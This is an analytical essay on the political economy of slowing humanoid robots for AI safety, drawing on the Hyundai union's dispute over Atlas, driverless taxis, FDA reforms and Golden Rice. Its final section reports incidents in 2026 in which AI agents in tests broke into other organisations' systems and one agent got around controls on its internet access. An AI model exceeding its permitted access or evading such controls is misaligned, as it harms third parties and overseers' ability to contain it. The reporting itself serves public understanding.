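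The number of losers matters as well as the size of the loss. If the same $10 billion loss were spread across 5,000 nursing homes, each would lose $2 million and none would pay for the campaign alone. Even among a few firms, one may pay for the rest. If the campaign cost $1.5 billion, and the largest firm stood to lose $6 billion and the other four $1 billion each, only the largest would find it worth funding alone. Olson (2008), in the dictionary article *collective action*, calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small".

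Large groups can still organise if they have what Olson calls selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. Some unions make membership a condition of the job. American farm organisations deduct dues from the rebates that farmers get from cooperatives, and doctors' associations offer members referrals and professional journals. Olson observes that such incentives are more often available to well-paid and established people. The unemployed, for example, have no workplace to picket.

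### Wilson's four kinds of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought economists were too quick to assume that industries control the agencies that regulate them. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he sent students to see how agencies actually worked. His theory sorts policies into four types, depending on whether the costs and the benefits are each concentrated or widely spread. The examples below apply these types to robots.

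| Benefits | Costs | Kind of politics | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest group | A ban on humanoids in car plants, which protects union members at the makers' expense |
| Concentrated | Spread | Client | A subsidy for robot makers, paid for by all taxpayers |
| Spread | Concentrated | Entrepreneurial | A worldwide cap on robots, if makers bear most of the cost |
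| Spread | Spread | Majoritarian | Robot safety inspections, paid for out of general taxation |

Restraint for the sake of AI safety looks most like entrepreneurial politics. Closing tax loopholes, an example in Stanford GSB's handout *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001), seems to belong to the same type. Such policies do pass, but usually because a legislator, journalist or campaigner takes up the cause of people who have not organised themselves, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s. Scandals and accidents help because they make a thinly spread danger vivid for a while.

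Gustavsson (1980) explains in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* that Wilson's scheme classifies changes in policy. The type can therefore depend on when a government acts. A cap on humanoids before anyone has built a large factory takes little from any existing firm. The same cap ten years later could close factories and lead their workers to oppose it.

### Whose losses are concentrated

Robot makers and their investors fit Olson's example well. Hyundai Motor Group, which owns the American robot maker Boston Dynamics, wants about 25,000 of its Atlas humanoids in its car plants over the next few years. It also plans an American factory that could build 30,000 robots a year, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (2026). At the industry's estimated price of about 200 million won per Atlas, a full year's output would be worth 6 trillion won,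 or roughly $4.5 billion, and a strict cap could eliminate most of it.

Shareholders can also see their losses. Hyundai Motor's shares rose by about 65% in the two weeks around the unveiling of Atlas in January 2026 (Chea, 2026, *Optimus joins Tesla’s line, but Atlas can’t even cross Hyundai’s plant*). They peaked at 755,000 won in June but fell to 312,000 won by mid-October, close to where they had started. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor steps up physical AI push amid Chinese competition, stock slump* (2026) attributes the fall to weak car earnings and doubts about when robots would make money. Boston Dynamics has reportedly lost about 1.7 trillion won in five years. Investors who react this strongly to doubts about profits would certainly notice a law against selling the robots.

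Caregivers could each lose a lot and still fail to organise. Suppose a limit costs a million caregivers $5,000 each, or $5 billion, which is half the loss of the five firms. They could fund the $100 million campaign with $100 each. But any one of them could keep her $100 and get the same result, and she may not have a free evening for a meeting. She also can't go on strike without hurting the mother she cares for.

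Each taxpayer would lose little. In the earlier estimate for Japan, the extra tax came to about 320 yen a month per resident, which is too little for anyone to start a campaign over, even though it adds up to some 40 billion yen a month nationally. Frail people could lose the most relative to what they have, but they vote less than other older people, and no bill or bank statement shows the help they are missing. Olson calls people like this the "forgotten groups" who suffer in silence.

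So the costs of restraint are only partly concentrated. Many of the losers would not fight a limit, which makes it easier to pass than Olson's five-firm example suggests. For the same reason, a government could do a great deal of harm to frail people and caregivers before anyone forced it to reconsider.

### Which groups can lobby

Robot firms are few and have large sums at stake, but humanoid makers are still a small industry. tv3.lt's *Robotai ateina į automobilių gamyklas* cites figures from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, showing that firms sold about 7,000 humanoids for industrial and professional use in 2025. By comparison, firms installed some 542,000 conventional industrial robots in 2024. Humanoid makers get their political strength partly from their owners and customers, which include some of the world's largest carmakers, and partly from governments,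 such as Japan's, that already want the industry to grow.

Care providers are more numerous, but most already belong to trade associations, such as the American nursing home association AHCA/NCAL, because the state sets or pays so much of their income. These associations devote much of their effort to fees. If a limit on robots left providers short of staff, the associations could ask the government to lift the limit or to pay more per resident. They may push mainly for higher fees, which help every member at once, because robots that do not yet work well would not help their members.

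Older people's associations have overcome Olson's problem. AARP attracts tens of millions of Americans partly through members-only discounts and insurance sold under its name. Olson argues that large pressure groups like this gain their power as a by-product of the other things they do for members. AARP could be a formidable opponent of slowing robots if it chose to be. But most of its members don't need care, and pensions and drug prices matter to far more of them than robots do.

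Groups made up only of caregivers have less to sell, and their members have less time. They often depend on larger organisations to speak for them, as American caregivers do when AARP publishes surveys about their lives. Care workers' unions also struggle because their members are spread across many small workplaces, many work part-time, and a strike would leave frail residents unwashed, whereas a strike at a car factory only stops production.

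By this reasoning, robot firms and factory unions have the most power to influence whether robots are slowed, and they would often be on opposite sides. Older people's associations might have as much power but would use it only if robots became one of their priorities. These are inferences from Olson's theory, not measurements of lobbying. A group with a sympathetic story can sometimes have more influence than other groups with similar budgets.

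### The Hyundai union's stand against humanoids

South Korea had an early dispute over factory robots in 2026. Hyundai said in January that it would start using its humanoid robot Atlas at its plant in Georgia, in the United States, in 2028 and then expand its use. On 22 January the union at Hyundai Motor declared that "not a single robot" could enter the production floor without its agreement. *Hyundai union moves to block humanoid robots on production lines* (Lee Su-jeong, 2026) reports the union's reasoning that keeping one post staffed around the clock takes three workers, who cost 300 million won a year, while a robot needs only maintenance once the company has bought it.

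The Korea Herald's *Union backlash over Atlas robot highlights looming industry challenge* gives an estimate of 14 million won a year for that maintenance. If one Atlas did the work of three people, it would save 286 million won a year and recover its price of about 200 million won in eight or nine months. But a robotics researcher told the newspaper that Atlas would need at least four or five years to become useful in a factory, and far longer to earn back its cost.

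The union had a legal basis for its demand. Its collective agreement requires Hyundai to give notice of new technology and to form a joint committee on job security that must reach a resolution. A labour lawyer quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Robot adoption to see rough road ahead* (2026) thought this could amount to a veto. South Korea's new "Yellow Envelope" law also widened the range of management decisions that unions can strike over. The union soon softened its position, saying it only wanted the discussions the agreement already required. President Lee Jae Myung suggested the threat might be a bargaining tactic, compared it with the Luddites' attacks on machines, and called robots in factories an irreversible trend.

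Korean law forbids employers to hire substitutes during a lawful strike, but according to the same newspaper, one lawyer doubted that the ban would cover robots. If he is right, unions have a reason to fight early, because each robot that enters a plant would weaken the union's next strike.

In June more than 86% of the Hyundai Motor union's members backed a strike (Lee Min-hyung, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*). The union demanded guaranteed employment and working conditions as AI arrived, along with a bonus equal to 30% of the previous year's net profit. Partial strikes began in July, and on 21 August the union held its first full-day strike in a decade. The strikes stopped production for 120 hours across two shifts. Industry estimates put the loss at 55,200 vehicles and 2.3 trillion won in sales, but Hyundai's own figure was more than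 1 trillion won (Lee Min-hyung, 2026, *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*).

How much the strikes were about robots is disputed. Hyundai insisted in July that they concerned pay and working conditions and had nothing to do with humanoids (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*). The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the settlement of 25 August fits its account fairly well, because the union won mostly money.

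Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor wage talks end in tentative deal* lists a rise of 100,000 won in monthly base pay, a large bonus, company shares, and 500 new production workers by 2028. The union valued the pay package at 40.84 million won per member, which comes to about 1.6 trillion won in total. The two sides agreed that Hyundai needed robots to compete. The company promised to share information about new projects, and AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026) adds that the two sides would discuss employment when the company introduced new businesses. None of the reported terms bans robots or guarantees that they won't replace workers. Members approved the deal on 31 August with 61.5% of the votes cast, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor union approves wage deal*.

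The threat of conflict may still have made Hyundai more cautious. At a meeting with investors the day after the settlement, it repeated that it would deploy robots in Georgia in 2028 but did not say how many or for what work. 김 (2026), in *'아틀라스' 상용화 청사진 제자리...현대차 "2028년 HMGMA 배치"만 재확인*, suggests that the company did not want to alarm workers who had yet to vote, though it may simply not have had the figures. In September, a centre for training Atlas began full operation at the Georgia site, where there is no union resistance.

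The union's strength won its members a great deal but did not visibly slow the robots. The old collective agreement remains, and the union could still use it when Atlas reaches Korean plants, but Hyundai's history gives reason to doubt that the union will block the robots for good. Chang Tai-woo, an industrial engineer, told The Korea Herald that the union fiercely opposed "smart factory" technology in 2014, and that Hyundai now uses it throughout the country. He added that new technology is often tested in overseas plants first, so it has already been shown to work by the time it reaches Korea.

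### Allies who want different rules

Safety advocates might hope to gain political strength by allying with unions like this one. The economist Bruce Yandle gave such alliances their usual name, "bootleggers and Baptists", in 1983. Some American states banned shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers had a financial reason to keep the laws, because they had no legal competition on Sundays.

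Calling the union a bootlegger means only that it gains from the rule in a way unrelated to AI safety, not that it has done anything wrong. But the two allies may want different rules.

The union wants a say over robots in its own members' plants. It has little reason to object to robots elsewhere, even in industries where replacing workers would do the most to reduce AI's dependence on people. Newsway's *현대차 아틀라스, 반도체 공장 간다* (2026) reports that Boston Dynamics and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries will test Atlas in chip manufacturing from 2027. A safety advocate would worry far more about this test than about a robot sorting car parts in Ulsan, since AI systems can't run without chips. The advocate might accept parts-sorting robots at Hyundai if the world's total stock of robots stayed small, but the union could not.

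An employer can also win a union's consent through concessions. If Hyundai offered each worker a job until retirement in exchange for letting it install thousands of robots, the workers might sensibly accept, and the safety advocates would lose their ally. Robot makers could also become bootleggers. A cap that gave all the permits to existing makers would protect them from new competitors, so they might support such a cap if it were generous and oppose it if it were strict.

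Alliances like this have produced bad rules before. In the 1970s, American environmentalists and producers of high-sulphur coal both supported rules that required new power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) that letting power stations burn cleaner coal would often have been cheaper, but the high-sulphur producers would have lost their customers. A robot law written to please unions could similarly protect jobs at high cost and do little for safety.

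Not every union will oppose humanoids. Susanne Bieller of the International Federation of Robotics told Chea that Germany's strong unions support robots. But she represents the industry, and the article's examples, trials by BMW and Mercedes-Benz, took place in South Carolina and Hungary, so they are weak evidence of what German unions would accept.

### Large groups sometimes win

A well-known problem with Olson's theory is that people often contribute to causes when it predicts they won't. The political economist Ostrom notes that his claim became known as the "zero contribution thesis". In laboratory games where each player does best by keeping her money, many still put a good part of it into a common fund, though they tend to give less over time if they see others holding back. Olson accepted that unselfish people could act for a group, but he thought this rarely mattered in practice.

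Gunnar Trumbull makes a more political objection in *Strength in Numbers* (2012), a study of how consumers and other supposedly weak groups have won protection from governments. He argues that Olson overlooked how public suspicion of self-interest handicaps narrow industry groups. To win, these groups often need an ally whose cause seems legitimate. Large, poorly organised groups can provide that legitimacy, with officials or firms organising on their behalf.

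Safety advocates could win without a large budget if people trusted their motives more than the robot firms'. But the firms could respond by campaigning on behalf of frail people instead of themselves. A television advertisement about a widow who can't get to the toilet at night would be far more persuasive than one about Hyundai's share price, and it would describe a real need. If robot firms and older people's associations joined forces, they could become the most powerful opponents of slowing robots. Desperate patients can also campaign effectively without a firm's help, as AIDS activists did when they sought faster access to drugs.

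In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger question how well Olson's theory applies between countries. Most scholars had treated climate policy as a problem of free riding, where each country waits for others to bear the costs. Aklin and Mildenberger find little evidence that governments base their own efforts on what other governments do. Whether a country acts seems to depend more on the domestic conflict between industries that would lose from climate policy and those that would gain.

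If the politics of robots resemble those of climate change, whether South Korea restrains robots would depend more on Hyundai, its workers and the government than on what China does. But a country can act alone and still do less than it would if others had to match it, so free riding may matter more than Aklin and Mildenberger allow. Robots also differ from carbon dioxide, because each tonne Germany doesn't emit helps the climate whatever other countries do, unless the industry that would have emitted it moves abroad, while forgoing a robot factory might do nothing for safety if another country built one just like it.

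### Would some country always allow the robots?

Every country benefits from a safer world, but each bears the cost of slowing its own robots. Suppose Japan's participation in a slowdown gives the world $10 billion in safety benefits. Japan has about 1.5% of the world's people, so if everyone benefits equally, it receives about $150 million. If taking part costs Japan $3 billion, it is better off staying out, although its refusal leaves the world as a whole $7 billion worse off. China has far more people and would receive about $1.75 billion from a similar contribution, but that still might not cover its costs.

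The countries that would lose the most from slowing robots are often the ones whose cooperation matters most. Japan, Germany and South Korea have old populations and need care workers, and they also make robots or robot parts. China is aging quickly and has several of the leading humanoid makers. A limit on robots would reduce both these countries' exports and the care available to their older people.

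In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, makes the strongest argument that restraint would fail between countries. He assumes that AI becomes able to do all human mental work at a competitive cost, and reasons that it could then control robots too. A $30,000 robot that worked day and night in place of a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

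Binder estimates how fast such an economy could grow using official tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017. He finds that with robots in place of workers, physical output could double about every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. At one doubling a year, a country with a two-year head start would have four times the output of an otherwise equal rival. If one American state banned the robots, firms would build them in a neighboring state. If the United States gave them up, China could gain a much larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from building or importing robots. The temptation would never go away, and Binder expects that someone would give in to it.

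Binder's argument is powerful if his assumption about AI is right, but it is mainly about stopping robots for good. He accepts that regulation will slow them, and restraint requires only that. If a small country allowed the robots, starting with 1% of the world's industry and doubling it every year, it would need nearly seven years to match what the whole world has now. It would probably need longer if other countries refused to sell it chips and machine tools, because Binder expects such machines to be scarce at first. That delay could be useful for making AI safer, but it would be much shorter if the country were the United States or China.

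### What makes a treaty hold

No world government can force countries to keep a promise, so a treaty has to make keeping it worthwhile. The economist Scott Barrett developed this idea in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) and earlier work. For a treaty to last, he argues, each country must do better by joining than by staying out, and by complying than by cheating. The other members must also be willing to punish cheating, which they may not be if the punishment hurts them too. In his models, if members respond to cheating simply by cutting back their own efforts, a treaty tends to attract many countries only when cooperation adds little to what they would have done anyway.

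A well-designed treaty can change that. Suppose a country would earn $5 billion a year by making robots outside a treaty, but each member's refusal to trade with it costs it $1 billion. It would stay out if the treaty had four members but join if it had six, and by joining it would make staying out more expensive for the next country. The hard part is getting enough initial members to make joining worthwhile for the rest.

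The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is the best-known success. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Members had to stop buying CFCs, and later products that contained them, from countries outside the treaty. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid their additional cost of switching to other chemicals. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

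Circumstances also favoured the treaty. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could hope to sell the replacements. Scientists had measured the damage to the ozone layer. American officials estimated that the benefits to the United States alone, mainly fewer skin cancers, far exceeded the cost.

Robots meet some of these conditions. Few firms make capable humanoids today, so a treaty might need only a handful of countries at first. But Binder points out that a humanoid uses much the same kinds of parts as a car, and many countries make cars. Advanced chips would be easier to control than robot bodies because fewer firms can make them. Makers could switch to single-task machines, but these could do only part of the work that general-purpose robots would have done.

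A trade ban would also be weaker than it was for CFCs. A treaty could stop members from buying an outsider's robots, but the outsider could use them at home and export the cars they made. The Montreal Protocol's members faced the same problem with goods that were made with CFCs but did not contain them, such as some electronics, and decided that banning these goods was not feasible. Inspectors could not easily tell whether a robot had assembled a car. A ban on all trade with the outsider would avoid this problem, but it would hurt the members so much that the outsider might not believe the threat.

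Countries do not yet agree on the benefit of a delay either. Nobody has measured how much safer slowing robots would make the world, and experts such as Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when robots could end AI's dependence on people. A government that expects a delay to add little safety has little reason to accept even a small loss of care for its older people.

Under the ozone treaty, rich countries paid poorer ones to stop using ozone-depleting chemicals. But slowing robots would cause some of the largest losses of care in rich, aging countries such as Japan, and voters elsewhere are unlikely to send them money. An exemption for care robots would be easier to agree on, as would visas for care workers, which could also benefit younger and poorer countries.

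### Paying the people who lose

In the five-firm example, the winners gain ten times what the losers lose, so they could in principle compensate the losers in full and still be better off. But a lower risk of catastrophe produces no income that a government can tax. Taxpayers still have to fund the compensation, and they may never know whether the limit protected them.

Governments also can't identify exactly who lost what, because nobody knows which households would have had a robot. They could instead pay everyone in a broad category. Germany's care insurance already gives people who rely on relatives a monthly allowance, which rises with their level of need and which they can pass on to the relative who helps them. Japan's scheme pays for services and has no such allowance. A country that limited robots could introduce an allowance like Germany's or raise an existing one.

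The care insurance scheme in the town with the fixed fee could afford this. Paying relatives the full fee for their extra hours would use $1,800 of the $3,000 a week that the scheme saved when the robots disappeared. However, $20 an hour might not make up for a lost career or years of broken sleep.

Money helps a frail woman who lives alone less, because the town is still short sixty hours of care a week and she may find nobody to hire. To compensate her, the government has to bring in more care workers by raising the fee and requiring employers to spend the increase on staff, as Illinois did in 2022. By the earlier estimate, that could cost the town about $3,500 a week more than using robots would. A government could put that spending in the same law as the limit on robots, so that one could not continue without the other.

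Without a rule like that, compensation is likely to go to those who can demand it. Hyundai's workers shut down a production line and won packages worth about 41 million won each. A caregiver in Ulsan whose mother might one day have had a robot has no similar way to apply pressure, and neither the company nor the government is likely to ask what compensation she would accept.

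## When costly restraint held and when it gave way

If Olson was right that small groups with a lot at stake usually get their way, companies should be able to defeat most limits on their products, while scattered people who lose from a limit should have to put up with it. Five disputes offer a rough test, based on who lost from the restraint, whether they knew it, whether they had an organisation to fight for them, and whether the restraint lasted. None of the five is about care robots. They also probably make restraint look more fragile than it is, because limits rarely become well known unless somebody fights them.

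### Driverless taxis in American cities

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in cities such as Phoenix and San Francisco. A limit on general-purpose robots would not cover these taxis, but the dispute over them involves similar groups: workers who fear for their income, a company with a lot to gain, and people who need help getting around.

In July 2025 Boston's city council held a four-hour hearing on driverless cars (GBH, 2025). Unions and most of the city officials who spoke were sceptical. Carl Richardson, who is legally blind and coordinates disability access at the Massachusetts State House, said the cars would help older people as well as disabled people, and that he had turned down jobs because he couldn't get to them. He told Boston 25 News that a driverless car would let him visit his mother in her nursing home without his wife.

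By October 2025 Boston's city council was considering an ordinance that would keep driverless taxis out of the city until it had studied their effect on drivers' jobs, and would then require a human operator in every car (Claims Journal, 2025). *‘Attack on our way of life’* (Cristantiello, 2025) describes the hearing. Waymo's representative called the proposal an unprecedented ban. The head of the Carroll Center for the Blind said human drivers routinely refuse blind passengers, and a speaker for the National Federation of the Blind of Massachusetts said the cars could help blind people find work. Drivers and the Teamsters union spoke for the ordinance, as did a paramedic who feared that a stalled taxi would block her ambulance. One driver said he had stopped on the way home from a hospital so that his 90-year-old passenger could relieve himself, and doubted that a robot would have done the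 same.

The council did not vote. Boston still had no such rule a year later, when Minneapolis nearly became the first American city to adopt one. The taxis have stayed out of Boston anyway because Massachusetts does not allow them.

The state government considered changing that. *Maura Healey drops driverless-car plan after labor pushback* (Bennett, 2026) reports that an official working for the governor discussed the idea with union leaders in April and May 2026. The leaders rejected it, and the economic development bill that followed left it out. The unions included the new App Drivers Union, which represents about 70,000 people who drive for companies such as Uber. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a transport consultant who called unions "a pretty substantial voting bloc". At a later hearing in Cambridge, the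 city's disability coordinator said the cars were a key to independence for many disabled people (Boston 25 News, *Rideshare union speaks out against autonomous vehicles in Cambridge*, 2026).

New York followed a similar course. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting companies run driverless taxis outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan on 19 February because it lacked support in the legislature. WSKG's *In reversal, Hochul says no way on Waymo outside New York City* (2026) reports that a poll that month found self-driving cars deeply unpopular in the state, and that a drivers' group collected more than 20,000 signatures for a ban. The city's trial of eight Waymo cars, all with a person at the wheel, expired on 31 March. Zipper (2026), in *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype*, saw no sign that the mayor was eager to revive it.

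The lobbying totals are weak evidence that the drivers beat a much richer opponent. *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (Jefferson, 2026) reports that the two companies spent that amount lobbying New York officials in the first half of 2026. But most of the money seems to have gone to a campaign for changes to insurance, on which an Uber-backed group reported spending $12.7 million. Uber was also not simply on Waymo's side. *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (Streetsblog Empire State, 2026) notes that a drivers' group with links to Uber cheered the governor's retreat.

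Elsewhere the results are mixed:

- In Minneapolis, the council voted 7–6 on 1 October 2026 to require a licensed person in every driverless taxi, with immediate access to the steering and brakes. The mayor vetoed the rule as a "backdoor" ban, as FOX 9's *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026) reports. Two weeks later the council voted 7–5 to override him, two votes short of the nine it needed.
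- In Washington, D.C., a bill would let the taxis in by 2028. The first version allowed 200 vehicles, according to Mondaq's *Hearing On D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits And Concerns* (2026). The version awaiting a committee vote in November allowed 800, set rules on access for disabled people and gave drivers the right to organise, according to FOX 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* (2026).
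- In California, where the taxis already ran, the Teamsters asked regulators in February 2026 to suspend Waymo's licence after one of its cars struck a child, who was not injured (*Los Angeles Times' California’s Teamsters call for Waymo ban*, 2026). Waymo was still operating in San Francisco in May.

Existing law in Massachusetts and New York already kept the taxis out, so the unions only had to stop a new law from passing. That advantage did not depend on the number of drivers. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) counts at least eight states where similar bills stalled that year. In Minneapolis, the unions' allies needed a new rule, and the mayor alone was able to veto it. His veto did not let the taxis in, however. Minnesota's legislature had failed in May to agree on a law allowing them, according to CBS News' *Waymo's future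 in Twin Cities uncertain* (2026).

Public opinion is harder to judge. The New York poll suggests that voters were wary of the cars regardless of what the unions did, while a Massachusetts survey by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, found that most voters wanted wider access. Blind people's groups knew what they were missing and argued for it well, but they were too few to outweigh the drivers. Older people had even less of a voice, since others mostly spoke for them at the Boston hearings.

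These limits are also recent. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that the US transport secretary asked Congress in July 2026 for a pilot programme that could override state laws. If Congress agrees, the limits that drivers won in the states may have little effect.

### AIDS patients and the drug regulator

In the 1980s a new drug often took the better part of a decade to get through human trials and be approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator. The long process was meant to protect patients from unsafe drugs. Congress had tightened the rules in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. But people with AIDS often died within a year or two of diagnosis, so they would not live to see new drugs approved under these rules.

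They also had good reason to think a drug could help. In 1986 researchers stopped a trial of the drug AZT ahead of schedule after 19 patients taking a placebo had died, compared with one taking AZT. The FDA approved AZT in March 1987. That month activists in New York founded ACT UP, a protest group whose members taught themselves pharmacology and trial design and argued with officials about the details. On 11 October 1988 more than a thousand demonstrators surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested about 180 of them.

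Later that month the FDA issued rules that let it approve drugs for life-threatening diseases after fewer trials. In 1989 it began letting patients take another drug, ddI, during its trial if they could not join the trial. By the end of 1992 it could approve a drug based on its effect on a laboratory measure, such as a count of immune cells, before anyone had shown that patients lived longer.

The protest cannot have been the only cause of the October rules, because officials had been drafting them since the summer. Vice President George H. W. Bush, who led a government effort to cut regulation, had asked for faster procedures, which drug companies also wanted. The activists had allies on the political right who cared little for the rest of the activists' programme. No large group earned its living from slow approvals, so none defended the old rules the way taxi drivers have defended the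 requirement that cars have drivers.

Restraint only partly gave way here, since the FDA kept its power to demand trials and most drugs still went through the ordinary process. Some activists came to want more caution. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, asked the FDA not to rush approval of saquinavir, a new kind of AIDS drug, because quick approvals had left patients and doctors unsure which drugs worked.

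Family caregivers are unlikely to protest the way the AIDS activists of ACT UP did. A daughter caring for her mother would have to leave her alone to spend a night in jail, while a man who expected to die within a year had little to lose by it. Many AIDS activists also lived close together in a few cities and already belonged to gay community organisations. People with a fast-moving paralysing illness might be a closer parallel, because they know exactly what a care robot could do for them and how little time they have to use it.

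The trade-off also differed because the people harmed by the FDA's delay were the same people its trials protected, so they could decide for themselves how much risk to take. A frail woman who wants a robot cannot make that decision for everyone else who would bear the risk of an AI catastrophe.

### Ride-hailing in Japan

Japanese law has long barred people from carrying paying passengers in private cars without special permission. When Uber began a trial with private drivers in Fukuoka in 2015, the transport ministry told it to stop. For years afterwards, Uber's main passenger business in Japan was dispatching ordinary taxis.

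Older people in the countryside had the most obvious need for more transport. Bus routes were closing, and the government was urging older drivers to give up their licences. About 600,000 people did so in 2019, after an 87-year-old driver killed a mother and her young daughter in Tokyo. Older rural people without a car could wait a long time for a taxi, and some towns no longer had any. Rural votes also carried extra weight in elections.

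Rural voters did not end the ban, though. Taxi companies had a national federation, allies in parliament and ties to local politicians, and they argued that amateur drivers would be unsafe. A widow who could not get to the doctor probably wanted transport of any kind, and had little reason to campaign for an app she had never used. The government could meet some of her needs without disrupting the taxi business. From 2006 it let towns and non-profit groups run paid services with local people's cars where taxis and buses were scarce. In 2016 a non-profit in Kyotango, on the Sea of Japan, started such a service using Uber's app.

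Japan loosened its ban on private drivers carrying paying passengers more widely after taxis became scarce in the cities. The number of taxi drivers fell by about a fifth during the pandemic, and when tourists returned in 2023, queues formed at stations and airports. That August a former prime minister, Yoshihide Suga, called for an end to the ban. From April 2024 the government let private drivers carry passengers in parts of Tokyo, Kyoto and other cities, but only when taxis were short and only under the management of taxi companies. In June it put off deciding whether to let firms like Uber run their own services.

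The taxi companies lost the ban in its old form but kept control of what replaced it. Much of the argument for change was about the needs of older rural people, but the first big areas to open were cities full of tourists and office workers. Even full legalisation might not have helped the widow much, because a village with no taxi driver may also have few younger people willing to drive strangers. A robot, however, could work in a village that has no workers left.

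### Genetically modified crops and Golden Rice

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have added or changed in a laboratory. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had delayed approvals unduly. EU farmers still grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. European shoppers had little reason to object to the restraint, because the first GM crops saved farmers money on pest control but looked and tasted the same to shoppers.

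Golden Rice was meant to help people who were much worse off. In 2000 a team led by Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced rice that contained beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has long estimated that vitamin A deficiency blinds hundreds of thousands of children a year, and that about half of them die within a year of losing their sight. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that the delay in introducing the rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life over a decade in India alone.

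In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for growing. In April 2024 a Philippine court revoked the permit after a petition by Greenpeace, a farmers' network called MASIPAG and others, who argued that nobody had shown the rice to be safe. The risk of blindness from vitamin A deficiency, which the rice was meant to reduce, fell on children rather than on the farmers who opposed the rice or the scientists who had developed it. Those children's parents were unlikely to know about the rice or the hearings on it.

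How much of the harm came from restraint is open to dispute. The first version of the rice had very little beta-carotene, and a much richer one appeared only in 2005. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argue that breeders then struggled to match the yields of the varieties farmers already grew, and that opposition therefore explains less of the delay than its critics claim. Vitamin A capsules also reach many children. Wesseler and Zilberman's estimate is therefore best read as the harm restraint would have caused if the rice had been ready and people had eaten it.

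In 2001 Indian officials found thousands of acres in Gujarat planted with an unapproved GM cotton that killed bollworms, the caterpillars that were destroying ordinary cotton that year. The national government ordered the crop destroyed. Farmers who could see healthy plants beside ruined ones refused to give it up, and the government approved GM cotton the following March. Approval of a different GM variety was already under way, so the farmers may only have hastened it. Eight years later India imposed a lasting halt on a GM aubergine that farmers had not yet been able to grow commercially.

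### The pauses in frontier AI in 2026

In the newest case, unusually, the companies that stood to lose from restraint imposed it on themselves. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later it began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

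Its rival Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on how fast to move, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, according to the news agency ANI. However, the only step either company promised on its own was to let in outside evaluators, who may find dangers but whose presence does not itself slow development. Anthropic released a new model ten days after the essay.

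On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the controls on its internet access. Within days, the company announced another pause, covering other training, testing and tool-using work with its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to that incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had more safeguards. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters.

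Others did not want to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to, though his company, Meta, had delayed a model over safety and security. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary, non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The next day Google announced a new frontier model, with restricted access at first. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

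These pauses were only partly a victory for a diffuse benefit over a concentrated cost, because a company whose agents break into other people's computers also faces concentrated costs if it carries on, such as lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. A senator had opened an inquiry into OpenAI by early September. The pauses show that AI companies will stop for a while when their own systems cause trouble they can see. They are weak evidence of whether the companies would accept a long limit to prevent a disaster that has not happened. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had weakened its earlier promise to pause if its safeguards fell short, and would no longer do so unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

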